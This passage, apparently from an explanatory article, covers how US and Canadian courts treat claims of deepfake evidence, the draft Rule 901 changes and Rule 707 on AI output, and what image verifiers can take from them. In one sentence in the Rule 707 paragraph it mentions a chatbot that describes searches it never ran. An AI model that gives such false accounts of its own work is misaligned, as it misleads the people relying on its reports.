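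The requirement for specific evidence is partly a defence against the liar's dividend. The committee points out in its draft note that judges can already exclude general demonstrations of how easy faking is. In *United States v. Peterson*, an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to allow a demonstration of how to fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes similar guidance for Canadian judges, which advises them neither to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration. In one Ontario case cited in the guidance, the court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

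A verifier can apply the same principle. "AI could have made this" is true of almost any picture, so it isn't evidence against a particular one, whereas a contradiction between the picture and the known layout of the street is. But a verifier shouldn't copy the courts' low bar for accepting an item. In court, a named witness usually testifies under oath and the other side can ask questions. An anonymous picture on social media has neither safeguard, and fakes are probably much more common among disputed posts than among court exhibits.

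*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges in January 2026 and received 931 responses (45%). Only 15 of those judges had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, though the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. One judge's response led the committee to a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings helped get a person indicted. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

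Brinsa also describes committee reporter Daniel Capra's proposed list of facts that could support a claim of fabrication. Some are specific, such as inconsistent timestamps or independent evidence that contradicts the item. The list also includes missing metadata, which would be weak support if the picture came from social media. Suppose that 95% of fakes and 80% of real pictures there have lost their metadata. If a picture was equally likely to be fake or real beforehand, missing metadata would raise the chance that it is fake only to 54%. Missing metadata would be stronger evidence if someone who claimed to have taken the picture couldn't produce the original file.

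Wang, Cerrone and Sevier argue that the committee's draft doesn't go far enough. They would require proof of authenticity once the other side gave a "specific, articulable basis" for suspecting AI, a standard that seems easier to meet than the draft's first step. This would catch more fakes, but it would also make it easier to force the owner of a genuine recording to pay to prove it's authentic. They want courts to routinely use technical screening, provenance records and experts, without letting any single tool decide authenticity.

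The committee's other draft, Rule 707, would affect verifiers more directly. It covers AI output that a party offers without an expert when the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The rule would probably cover a printout of a chatbot's verdict that a video is fake. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, which would usually require an expert. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether developers have validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce the result. A party would have difficulty meeting that standard with a chatbot that gives different verdicts on the same video or describes searches it never ran.

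Neither rule is in force. In May 2026 the committee decided that deepfakes did not yet justify an amendment, but that it would keep a draft ready in case they did. It also held back a revised Rule 707 for further study. At its October meeting, one panelist, OpenAI policy lawyer Shira Anderson, doubted that there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.
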